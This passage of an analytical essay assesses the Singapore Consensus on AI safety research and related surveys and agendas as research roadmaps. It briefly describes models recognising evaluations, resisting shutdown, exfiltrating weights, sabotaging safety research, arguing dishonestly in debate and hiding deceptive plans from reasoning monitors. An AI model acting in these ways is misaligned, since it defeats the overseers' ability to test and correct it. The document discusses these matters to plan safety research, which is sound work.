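They judged verification and protocols less risky than the other fields. Verification means checking a claim that a country or company has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and protocols mostly write down what everyone already knows. They saw more risk in shared infrastructure, because computers meant for safety research can also train dangerous models. They also saw more risk in evaluation, because the methods testers use to draw the best possible performance out of a model can also be used to improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. The Consensus has a similar caveat, that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share.

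Bucknall and colleagues leave aside the specific benefits of cooperating in each field, so their comparison covers only the risks and does not give an order of priority. How easily work on a topic can be shared is separate from how much the topic matters. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States was able to give the Soviet Union the basic designs of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonations, partly because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. That simplicity does not show whether such devices were the most urgent problem in nuclear safety.

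The Singapore Consensus also warns that it does not label every example, so a missing label means nothing. All four labels are in risk assessment and control, and the 28 development items have none, although examples were promised in the introduction for all three areas. The label would help a diplomat looking for a first joint project with a rival, and incident reporting would be a sensible choice. A funder with a fixed budget would still have to rank the topics.

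### Why the dates and owners are missing

The Singapore Consensus offers three possible reasons for these gaps. One is its scope, which excludes policy research. Casper and Mindermann repeat this limit in the second edition, which they call "not a policy document". This justifies leaving out laws and regulators' duties, and perhaps not telling governments what to fund, but it doesn't explain the lack of technical targets. How much tampering a safeguard should withstand is an engineering question, and the semiconductor roadmap contained many such targets but little policy.

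Contributors took part in a personal capacity and could not commit their employers, which explains why the Singapore Consensus names no organizations to deliver the work. It explains little else. In particular, it doesn't explain the lack of dated targets, because the ITRS published 15 years of them without any promises from the companies behind it.

The most convincing reason the Singapore Consensus doesn't rank its research topics or set deadlines is that it aims to record broad agreement. It quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think losing control of AI is implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because the consequences would be so bad. People who disagree this much can easily agree that controlling very powerful systems and improving audits, for example, are both worth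 studying, but they will not agree on which should come first or when the methods have to be ready.

Even so, the contributors could have published their disagreement. They list the Delphi method among the techniques for assessing future risks. In this method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Using it on the research items would have produced a range of dates, or at least shown which items people disagreed about most. The published account of the process describes comments and revisions but does not mention estimates or a vote. The wish for agreement is also a poor excuse for the patchy status judgements, since the contributors evidently agreed on a dozen or more.

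Lack of time may have played a part, though probably a small one. The chip industry's first workshop lasted only three days, but its working groups had prepared beforehand and included engineers from the companies that would have to do the work. In Singapore, academics drafted a list of topics and company researchers commented on it. The company researchers know best how long a safety method takes to build, but nobody appears to have asked them for a schedule.

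### What the organisers wanted from it

The organisers described the purpose in different ways. Before the text was finished, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the participants that they were there "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). The first such conference, in December 2023, had produced twelve questions about the future of AI, and this one was supposed to move "from questions to action". Teo thus used the word "roadmap" before the press and agency staff did.

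Tegmark described a more modest aim. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the joint declaration at an international AI summit in Paris. According to Davies, Tegmark thought the summit had left the false impression "that people don't agree about AI safety", and that the Singapore government was clever to show otherwise. A ranking would have hindered this aim by giving some people a reason to leave their names off the document. The text fits Tegmark's description much better than the minister's.

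On 28 May 2025, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed AI safety behind closed doors in Singapore. According to Teo's (2025) *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, they acknowledged the Consensus as important for driving "future global conversations". They also wanted companies and universities to do joint research with government funding, but the summary includes no funding amount, no deadline and no country that agreed to take on a topic.

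In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, given at the opening of the second meeting a year later, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, but did not name the funders or the projects.

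## What changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions

The review test could not apply to the Singapore Consensus until its second edition came out in July 2026. To pass, that edition would have to report what had happened to the 57 items from 2025.

IMDA, the Singapore agency behind both meetings, said it held the second because AI had changed so much in a year. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo said she hoped the meeting would update the choice of priority areas, and she expected systems of several AI agents to be discussed. These are good reasons to revise a list, but a list can be revised without finding out what came of the previous one.

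The 2026 edition took longer to produce than the first, which had taken twelve days. The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May, and the text followed in July. Casper and Mindermann also had a steering committee of 14, up from eight academics, including one member from IMDA and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

### Fewer items and a fourth area

The table below counts the items of both editions in the same way.

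| Area | Items in 2025 | Items in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 8 | 10 |
| Development | 28 | 20 |
| Control | 21 | 5 |
| Societal resilience | none (one item under control) | 9 |
| Total | 57 | 44 |

Societal resilience means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards don't stop. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, so that a terrorist who gets a recipe from a chatbot still can't buy the ingredients. The 2025 edition covered the subject in one paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a fourth area in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

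Much of the new area is material moved from the 2025 edition. Five of its six items on monitoring the "AI ecosystem", meaning all the models, users and hardware in circulation, have forerunners in the 2025 chapter on control. The sixth is new and concerns how AI companies use their own models internally. By 2026 developers were using unreleased models to build the next ones and to automate safety checks, with no outside oversight. The contributors want basic measurements, such as how research effort divides between people and AI, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated work on capabilities.

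### What became of the 2025 items

The 2026 edition repeats the item on secure, double-blind testing almost word for word, including the judgement that the remaining work is largely engineering. Casper and Mindermann add that academics now firmly agree on the value of deeper access for outside testers, and that practice lags behind what is technically possible. The new edition also weakens the ideal slightly, from saying that testing arrangements "should enable" double-blindness to saying that "it could be possible" for them to do so.

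Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons, no longer have their own heading in the 2026 edition, but they still get a long paragraph. The central judgement is still that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful ability, but the evidence of danger has changed a good deal. The 2025 edition gave the example of a model that explained how to build bombs when people asked in Morse code. The 2026 edition cites models that outperform PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols, and developers who can no longer rule out dangerous abilities in their own products. The science of these tests was described as "nascent" in 2025 and "not fully mature" in 2026, which doesn't make clear whether it has progressed.

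Testing has become less reliable in one respect. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues mentioned briefly, under another item, that a model may behave differently if it infers that it is in a simulation. The 2026 edition made this a separate item, "evaluation awareness", or a model's ability to recognise a test. When the testing firm Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model referred to the test so often that the firm concluded the results were not reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A status column for AI safety would therefore need to allow for solutions that stop working.

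Metrology, the science of measurement, had its own heading in 2025. Tegmark and colleagues complained that AI tests were not standardised, repeatable or precise, and often didn't measure what they were meant to. Better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, just as an engineer who knows the exact strength of a beam can use less steel. The 2026 edition has no such heading, but its item on benchmarks (standardised tests) still includes the complaint that test results don't carry over to the real world and a wish for reproducible benchmarks. The passages on safety margins and insurers' risk calculations are gone, with no explanation. This is an unfortunate loss for anyone who wants a roadmap, because a target needs an agreed way to measure whether it has been met.

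Progress is clearest for agent authentication, which lets a website check which AI agent it is dealing with. The 2025 edition covered it in a short item about protocols that still needed work. Casper and Mindermann describe both progress and gaps, much as a reviewer would. They report that developers increasingly give agents their own credentials, and that common protocols for communication and payment between agents are emerging. They also report that some popular agents ignore "robots.txt" files, in which websites set rules for automated visitors, and that the tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature.

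The editions also differ on how well open-weight models resist tampering. In the 2026 edition, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps of further training, while the 2025 edition gives a figure of a few dozen for safeguards more generally. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, and the writers do not compare them.

The 2026 edition also describes an experiment in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models given safeguards after training. Tegmark and colleagues had suggested research on changes to the original training, so one of their suggestions now had a measured result. If they had also set a target of a hundredfold increase in resistance to tampering, the 2026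 edition could have reported how far short of it the result fell.

Both editions recommend shared reporting of serious AI incidents, but the 2026 edition doesn't mention whether anyone had set up such a system in the meantime. Three months later, on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). A third edition could check whether the pilot went ahead.

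Some items have disappeared:

- *Corrigibility* is the study of how to build a powerful agent that lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. The 2026 writers discuss tests of whether models resist shutdown, but no longer list the problem of designing a model that has no reason to.
- *Model organisms*, the deliberately flawed test models, have no entry either. This is odd because Tegmark and colleagues had called the work important and cited a survey that found too little of it.
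- *Model editing*, which means making precise changes to what a model has learned, has lost its item. The introduction to the development chapter still names it among the techniques covered, which looks like an editing slip.

The main text also drops off-switches, but they appear in a companion report on AI agents. For the other three, a reader cannot tell whether the contributors thought the problem was solved, hopeless or less urgent, or whether they cut it to save space. The second edition therefore fails the review test for most of the 2025 items, though for a few, such as tampering, it contains enough for a patient reader to do the review herself.

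### A note on every topic

The most useful addition is a short note at the start of each of the 21 topics, divided into "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". In the note on training data, for example, the update is that carefully selecting the data can build strong safeguards into a model. The advantage is that this limits what the model knows about subjects like biological attacks. The challenge is that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow.

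An ITRS editor could have coloured that topic yellow. Mathematical guarantees of safety would still be red, since the listed challenge is that current methods are neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. Only some items in the 2025 edition had a judgement of this kind, while every topic in the 2026 edition has at least a place for one.

What the writers put in that place varies. The updates fall roughly into three groups, though another reader might move one or two topics:

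| What the update describes | Topics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A specific advance in research or in its use | 6 | The most advanced models make up false statements less often |
| Growth in AI's use, abilities or harms | 7 | Agents are more powerful, and incidents involving them are increasing |
| General activity, or the usual state of the field | 8 | Research on safety by design is "ongoing" |

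A funder can learn what the past year's research achieved from less than a third of the updates. "Ongoing" could describe a field that is about to succeed or one that has been stuck for a decade. The ITRS editors avoided this problem by making their working groups choose from a few colours, such as yellow and red, so that no group could answer only that research was continuing.

The contributors come closest to giving a rating in a separate list for policymakers. On child safety and fake sexual images, they write that "the science is comparatively mature", and that the binding constraints are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. The first two concern the use of existing solutions, and would justify a white cell in an ITRS semiconductor table. The third is an unsolved research problem, and in the same list the contributors call for reliable ways to remove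 a model's ability to turn photographs into fake nudes. The ITRS would have put filters and durable safeguards in separate rows with different colours.

### Priorities after a bad year

Each of the four areas also opens with recent events, 13 in total, and the research needed in response. For example, chatbots had encouraged harmful beliefs in psychologically vulnerable people, and some of these cases ended in suicide. In response, the contributors ask for quick, broad tests that could reveal unexpected risks before a company releases a model.

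This gives readers a reason for each priority, which the first edition rarely did. It may also favour problems that have already caused harm over those that haven't. Corrigibility, for example, matters most for systems more powerful than today's, so incidents in the news would rarely bring it to mind. Any such bias is only partial, since two of the 13 entries concern models that undermine human control, and one of these rests mainly on laboratory experiments.

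The list for policymakers arranges the research under seven headings, such as cyber misuse, mental health and loss of control. Under each, the contributors give the directions that "experts judge most urgent". This sounds like a ranking, but the section numbers show how little it leaves out. Between them, the seven headings and a final paragraph on common themes refer to 16 of the 21 topics. The five without a reference are:

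1. Truthfulness and honesty.
2. Trustworthy interaction between several agents.
3. Mathematical verification of safety.
4. Understanding how models work internally and why they behave as they do.
5. Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

Even this short list of lower priorities is doubtful. The advice that policymakers support systems for identifying agents is listed with the wrong section number, so the fifth omission is probably a mistake. A funder who relied on the other four omissions would conclude that research into models' inner workings can wait, but it is far from clear that the contributors meant that.

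In their conclusion, Casper and Mindermann describe a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities". Two sentences later they admit that "Not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research objectives. Both statements can be true if people agreed on what belongs on the list but disagreed about the order. In that case, it's unclear whose judgement "most urgent" reflects. The process is again described as rounds of comments, with no mention of a vote or a survey. The Singapore Consensus doesn't report which topics people disagreed about or how many were on each side.

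### Warnings in months

The second edition sounds more urgent than the first, and several passages speak of months:

- Many scientists expect cyberattack skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, to spread and cause disruption "within months".
- A major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years".
- Government preparations for terrorism that uses AI may be especially important "in the coming months".
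- Managing the cyber threats that follow Mythos will be crucial over the same period, partly as practice for the next generation of threats.
- Better evaluations of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months".

The first two are forecasts of harm, and the next two call on companies and governments to prepare. Only the last is about when research has to produce results, and it comes closest to a deadline. It still fails the target test because the contributors don't describe the evaluations they need. By December 2026, five months after publication, nobody could tell whether researchers had met the deadline.

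The contributors estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability. Once a closed model can find and exploit software flaws on its own, defenders therefore have roughly that long before anyone can download a model that does the same. The contributors also want faster ways of patching critical infrastructure. They could have set a better target, tied to a level of capability, by requiring the patching system to work before open models gain this ability. The estimate is rough, but planners could revise it every year.

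### Safeguards that companies did not use

A different finding raises doubts about how much a research roadmap could achieve. In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann write that "Many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". The claim is more cautious in the chapter on development, where "some" incidents were "likely" preventable. The methods are ordinary ones, such as further training, monitoring, and attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The writers blame a lack of incentives, and say that researchers had predicted some of the incidents and known for years how to mitigate them.

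The preventable incidents aren't listed, so it is hard to tell whether "some" or "many" is the right word. Fake nude images are probably among them. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to produce such images, while some commercial providers had no effective safeguards. A lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ITRS had no colour for a solution that exists but companies leave unused. It hardly needed one, because a chipmaker that ignored a better process would have fallen behind its competitors, whereas an AI company that leaves out a safeguard may save money and lose no customers. Even a perfect research schedule would not have helped with incidents like these. The contributors propose some research on the problem, including faster audits for companies under time pressure and studies of why organisations fail to apply safeguards. Most of the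 remedy would have to come from rules and incentives, which the Consensus excludes.

### The companion report on AI agents

The second edition comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which is nearly as long as the whole of the 2025 text. It deals with what developers and users of agents should do now, and only secondarily with research. The contributors compared the published practices of AI companies with standards and guidance from several countries, and drew out ten principles:

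| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

"Least privilege" means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. An agent booking a meeting may need to see a calendar, but it does not need to delete files. Anthropic argues that developers must restrict both the files an agent can change and its network access, because a hijacked agent can use either one to get around limits on the other. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes software, has network access switched off by default. Chinese, Singaporean and American bodies give similar advice, and the contributors call this one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus.

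Other principles are much less settled. "Multi-agent stability" is meant to prevent one agent's error from spreading to others and growing, and the contributors say this field is still being researched. They find the strongest agreement on design and development, and call their findings "exploratory". This is a rough but honest judgement of status, though they give it for groups of principles and don't use a scale.

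The companion report goes further than the main text in assigning responsibility. It states that no single party can make agents safe, and it divides the work for each principle. For least privilege, the agent's developer builds in a check before each tool use, the business that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud provider supplies an isolated environment for it to run in. Where duties overlap, whoever controls the product has to make sure the agent stays isolated.

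These are roles, not named organisations, and nobody has agreed to report on whether they carry out their duties. The duties also concern the safe use of agents, so the open research problems are still not assigned to anyone. But the contributors divided responsibility by role without committing any company to anything. They could have done the same for the 44 research items by stating which need access that only AI companies have, which suit universities, and which need government funding.

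## What open-problem surveys contain

Surveys need much less agreement than the Singapore Consensus did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) states that only its two lead authors necessarily endorse the whole paper. A survey could therefore include the rankings and deadlines that consensus documents tend to omit.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016), is the first in the series. Much of the public debate at the time was about superintelligent machines, which the researchers thought led to needless speculation. They wanted problems that people could start experimenting on at once. *Unsolved Problems in ML* (machine learning) *Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, followed in 2021. Both papers are older than ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but they are useful here because enough time has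 passed to check what became of their problems.

The newer surveys are longer or more specialised. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers the models behind today's chatbots in about a hundred pages. Reuel and colleagues cover technical tools for governing AI, such as ways to verify a company's claims about its model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers research into how models work internally.

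| Survey | Authors | Problems | What the reader gets for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 6 | 5 | An example with a cleaning robot, possible solutions and an experiment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 | 4 broad areas | Reasons to care, then directions for research |
| Anwar and colleagues | 42 | 18 challenges with 214 questions | A review of existing work, then questions |
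| Reuel and colleagues | 33 | 101 example questions | Reasons to care, then the gaps in current methods |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 29 | No numbered list | A discussion of methods and of what each use requires |

The most recent survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), reviews the procedures organisations use to identify, analyse and reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems.

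Ziosi and colleagues point out that many problems become visible only after researchers have made substantial progress, so the growth from five problems to hundreds of questions does not show that the field is losing ground. They also warn that a topic may have few listed problems because people don't yet understand it well enough to say what is missing.

Some of the same people also worked on several of the surveys and on the consensus documents that draw on them. Stephen Casper co-wrote four of the six surveys and the second Singapore Consensus. In the latter, Casper and Mindermann list Hendrycks, Bucknall and Plueckebaum among the contributors.

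### One problem from 2016 to 2024

The first problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) is how to avoid harmful side effects. The paper's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but she can't list everything else in the room that the robot should leave alone, such as the walls and the electrical sockets.

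A more general solution is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings at all. Amodei and colleagues consider several ways to do this and find a flaw in each:

1. The designer could penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. The robot would then resist changes that other people make. If somebody took a book off a shelf, it would have a reason to put the book back.
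2. She could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.
3. She could penalise the robot for having influence, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes hardly counts, since the robot can only press it or not press it. The robot might even smash a vase straight away to get rid of the option of smashing it later.

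"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment on side effects. A simulated robot has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them, and the layout changes on every attempt. If a method keeps the robot from hitting the vases, researchers should try it in real environments, where side effects are more varied. Eventually the method should also work in completely new applications.

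This nearly passes the target test. Other people can run the experiment and see whether the robot avoids the vases, and the three stages have a clear order. But Amodei and colleagues don't set a date or level of AI capability, or say how many vases the robot may break and still pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues were well placed to report the results, since two of the four, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. They promised a revised list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". They discuss side effects as unintended consequences, giving the example of websites that maximised clicks and ended up addicting their users. They recommend agents that prefer reversible actions to irreversible ones, and they ask for more complex test environments, which suggests that the existing ones were too simple. The survey doesn't report whether any robot had passed the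 vase test or which of the penalties had worked best.

The 2021 survey also has no heading for "safe exploration", the 2016 problem of how a system can learn by trial and error without making a disastrous mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why, but they may have merged it with another problem or thought it less important. They write that they focus on problems that remain unsolved, which might suggest that researchers had solved this one, but that seems less likely.

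By the time of the Anwar survey, researchers were building agents from language models, which take instructions in ordinary English instead of pursuing a mathematical reward. The old problem remained, because instructions can also be incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a folder may forget to say which files to keep. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Ruan and others in which such agents filled gaps in their instructions with faulty assumptions and took risky actions.

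They also report that researchers had proposed and tested several solutions on older, reward-driven agents. An agent could stop and ask a person when unsure, act conservatively, or work out from demonstrations what people wanted to keep intact. It was unclear how well these methods would carry over to language models. Question 49 on their list is therefore how to make language-model agents cope better with incomplete instructions and act more cautiously before taking actions with a large impact.

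Together, the three surveys show that researchers found methods worth testing on the earlier kind of agent, and that the problem outlasted a major change in technology and was still present in the language agents of 2023. The surveys don't report how well those methods performed, so a reader has to look up the individual experiments. Anwar and colleagues are asking about the last stage of the 2016 plan, in which a method has to work in new applications, but they don't mention the connection. They could have turned this passage into a review by adding a sentence on the result of each stage.

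The two specialised surveys published after 2023 don't continue this discussion. Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer. Sharkey and colleagues use "side effects" to mean the unwanted changes that researchers cause when they alter a model's internals.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) returns to the 2016 list, matches three of the five problems to real cases, and looks for aspects of each case that the original definitions miss. This is a useful test of how well Amodei and colleagues described the problems, but it doesn't track progress in solving them.

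### Experiments and gaps that could become targets

The oldest survey, by Amodei and colleagues, contains the most precise tests. One proposed test is to give a system its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts and check whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would with a reward every time. Another is whether a speech recogniser can tell when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech, without becoming less accurate on ordinary speech.

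Later surveys consist mostly of open questions. "How can we build more robust monitoring systems for LLM [large language model] agents?" is typical of the Anwar list. A student could write a good dissertation on this question, but any improvement would count as an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call their survey a "new roadmap", but the closest they come to a schedule is saying that work on their suggestions can start or continue "in the next few years".

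Reuel and colleagues often describe the limits of current tools precisely enough for someone else to set a target. For example, auditors may want to search a model's training text for private or harmful material. One existing search tool covers only the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train the model BLOOM. The survey also mentions a 45-terabyte public collection of English text, about 28 times as large. A planner could ask for a tool that searches a collection of that size by a certain date. Reuel and colleagues don't set such targets, and say they "make no claims about the feasibility" of solving the problems they list.

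Open-problem surveys include some judgements of where work on a problem stands. For example, a method called TRAK, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, has worked on small models but is unlikely to scale to the largest ones because it requires training several versions of the model. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that software for spotting unusual images still could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual. As in the Singapore Consensus, such judgements are scattered through the text, and many items have none.

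### What depends on what

Sharkey and colleagues do best at describing the state of the work and the order of its steps. They divide much of the work on understanding a model into three steps: breaking the model into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is right. The first step is already difficult because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it isn't a natural part to study.

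They then consider what people want to use this research for, and how much progress each use requires:

| Use | Breaking the model into parts | Describing the parts | Judgement in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a model's internals for signs of danger | Imperfect methods may be enough | Shallow descriptions may be enough | Likely feasible already |
| Steering a model's behaviour | Basic methods give some control | Basic descriptions give some control | Moderate success |
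| Noticing when a model acts for abnormal reasons | Needs better methods | May need little | Waiting mainly for the first step |
| Changing specific knowledge in a model | Needs better methods | Needs strong descriptions | Early techniques have flaws |
| Showing that nothing in a model would make it misbehave deliberately | Needs much better methods | Needs much better descriptions | Only weaker versions may be feasible soon |

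A funder can use the table to plan. One who wants results quickly should fund checks of a model's internals, while better ways of breaking models into parts would help with all of the last three uses. This is the beginning of a critical path in Garcia and Bray's sense. But the table has no dates, and its judgements are almost two years old in a fast-moving field.

Sharkey and colleagues also admit that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform simpler ones that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They report a complaint that researchers in the field have overrated their own tools by leaving out such comparisons. This matters for setting targets because a tool can improve every year on its own measure and still be worse than a simpler method.

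The other surveys do little to put their problems in order. Anwar and colleagues say readers can take the 18 challenges in any order. They chose problems that are undisputed, ready for research and relevant to current or upcoming models, but they don't rank them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety requires work on all four of their areas because each can catch failures that the others miss. For example, a model with good goals is still dangerous if a criminal can hack the computer it runs on. This is a fair argument against dropping an area completely, but a funder can't use it to decide where additional money would do the most good.

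### Who should do the work

Ziosi and colleagues go further than the earlier surveys in assigning responsibility. For each problem, they name the kind of organisation best placed to act, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. These are roles, much like those in the companion report to the second Singapore Consensus, so no particular organisation is responsible for any problem. Reuel and colleagues offer a weaker version of this, a table matching problems to the skills of cryptographers, hardware engineers and other specialists.

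Ziosi and colleagues also sort the problems by what is holding them up:

- Scientists or engineers do not agree on an answer.
- The practices that AI companies have developed conflict with established risk management.
- People agree on what to do, but organisations don't do it properly.

The last category would fit the incidents that, according to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented.

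### The case for a plain list

Anwar and colleagues mainly wanted to help newcomers to the field find a topic. They also wanted to counter the belief that important AI research costs more than universities can afford. Each of their 214 questions is roughly the right size for a dissertation, and a student with a small budget can answer one alone, without waiting for other people's results. Like most researchers who write open-problem surveys, they were not trying to schedule anyone's work.

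Ziosi and colleagues cite David Hilbert's 1900 list of unsolved problems in mathematics as a precedent. Hilbert set no deadlines and assigned no owners, yet his list influenced research for decades. The comparison is not entirely favourable to AI safety, because many of his problems had a clear end point. One asked whether a pyramid can always be cut into pieces that form any other pyramid with the same height and base area. Max Dehn soon settled the question by proving that it cannot. Nobody can settle in this way how to make an agent "more robust". Some of Hilbert's problems were vague too, such as putting physics on a firm mathematical basis, and people can still argue about whether anyone has solved them.

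Researchers in a young science may not yet know how to state the problem. Amodei and colleagues called their ideas about side effects preliminary and said they were still trying to define the problem more clearly. They pictured an agent whose designer writes down a mathematical reward. If they had drawn up a ten-year plan for penalising such an agent when it changes a room, much of the money might have gone into a kind of agent that soon mattered less. Anwar and colleagues expect parts of their own list to become outdated too, since better models may solve some problems as a by-product and others may change so much that the suggested research no longer applies.

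This is a good reason not to set detailed deadlines many years ahead, but a weaker reason to ignore timing altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They add that people need time to test safety methods, since even experts overlook mistakes. Mathematicians in the 19th century, for example, took years to find the flaw in an accepted proof that four colours are enough for any map. If both points are right, a safety method has to exist well before anyone needs it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how long before, or say which systems it has to be ready for.

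The field's youth is an even weaker excuse for leaving out status and review. Interpretability is a young field with disputed foundations, but Sharkey and colleagues could still judge which uses were feasible. Reviewing an old list doesn't require a forecast. Ziosi and colleagues plan to keep their list up to date in an online repository, where they could also record what became of each problem.

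## What institutes and companies commit to in their agendas

Unlike the contributors to a consensus document or a survey, an institute or a company can commit its own staff and money, so it could name an owner for every item in its agenda and perhaps set a date. It commits staff when it promises to do the work and money when it promises to pay for it, but it commits neither when it says only that someone should do the work.

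The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, has published a plan for its own staff and a list of questions it pays others to work on. Anthropic's recommendations are for work it would like outsiders to do.

### What AISI plans to do itself

AISI published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025 for potential hires, research collaborators, and other funders. The agenda describes ten areas of work, from cyberattacks and crime to ways of keeping AI agents under control. It names an eleventh, the misuse of AI in science, but gives no details. AISI says it can't publish all of its objectives because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't check its progress on the unpublished ones.

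AISI describes the future objectives in each area as a sample of topics "we plan to address", but some are firmer commitments than others. The control team "will focus on" four ways an agent could act against its developer, such as smuggling out a model's parameters or sabotaging safety research. The autonomous systems team is "interested in" research on how AI companies might lose control of their models, which does not commit AISI to doing any.

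The cyber team's plan to "build cyber range evaluations" is a typical item. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, here resembling that of a company or an industrial plant, where an AI agent must carry out a whole sequence of attack steps. Anyone can check whether AISI has built one, but the target is only partly defined because the agenda sets no date and no standard of realism. The status of the work is clearer. AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests, and found that such tests often understate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. The cyber team both does the work and answers for it, while no item in either Singapore Consensus has an owner in both senses. The range is one of five evaluation projects on the team's list, with no indication of which comes first.

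AISI says it chooses areas by looking for severe or widespread harm, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that suit a government-backed body. The criteria account for the inclusion of cyberattacks, but they are not enough to decide whether the next pound should go to cyber ranges or to studies of persuasion.

### Working backwards from a safety case

The alignment and control teams come closer to a roadmap because they start from what they would eventually have to prove. In a post published the day after the agenda, AISI's alignment team described a gap that the ITRS would have coloured red: "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

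The team's response is to write sketches of "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The agenda gives an example from the control team, about an agent that an AI company uses internally and that must not leak sensitive data. The argument rests on three claims:

1. The testers have brought out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
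3. The developer extrapolates cautiously from the tests when estimating the probability of a leak.

If nobody can defend the second claim, researchers know what to work on. Garcia and Bray's planners did much the same when they turned a fuel consumption goal into a processor specification. The main thing missing from the agenda's summary is the acceptable probability of a leak.

The alignment team applies the method to honesty. One technique it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. However, researchers have shown that a dishonest debater can construct an argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. If constructing an argument of size *n* takes *n*² steps and refuting it takes 2ⁿ, then for *n* = 50 the dishonest debater needs 2,500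 steps and the honest one needs about a quadrillion.

AISI is optimistic about solving this problem, though the solution may depend on strict assumptions. It also wants debate to withstand systematic mistakes by the human judges. It writes that both problems have to be solved "before scalable oversight protocols can be used in practice". These protocols are methods, such as debate, for supervising work that people cannot easily judge themselves. AISI adds that experiments must confirm the theory before anyone relies on the safety cases, so this part of the agenda passes the order test.

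The autonomous systems team plans to test models for abilities that would defeat a particular safeguard, and planners could use these tests to set targets tied to capability. For example, developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this stops working if the model learns to plan a deception without writing it down. A planner could require a replacement for the monitor to be ready before models pass the test for that ability.

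AISI doesn't set such a requirement, but it would be in a good position to enforce the timing because it follows capabilities closely enough to notice when a deadline was approaching. In a report on trends in advanced AI, AISI found that in 2025 models began completing cyber tasks that typically require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level tasks.

### Whether AISI went back to its list

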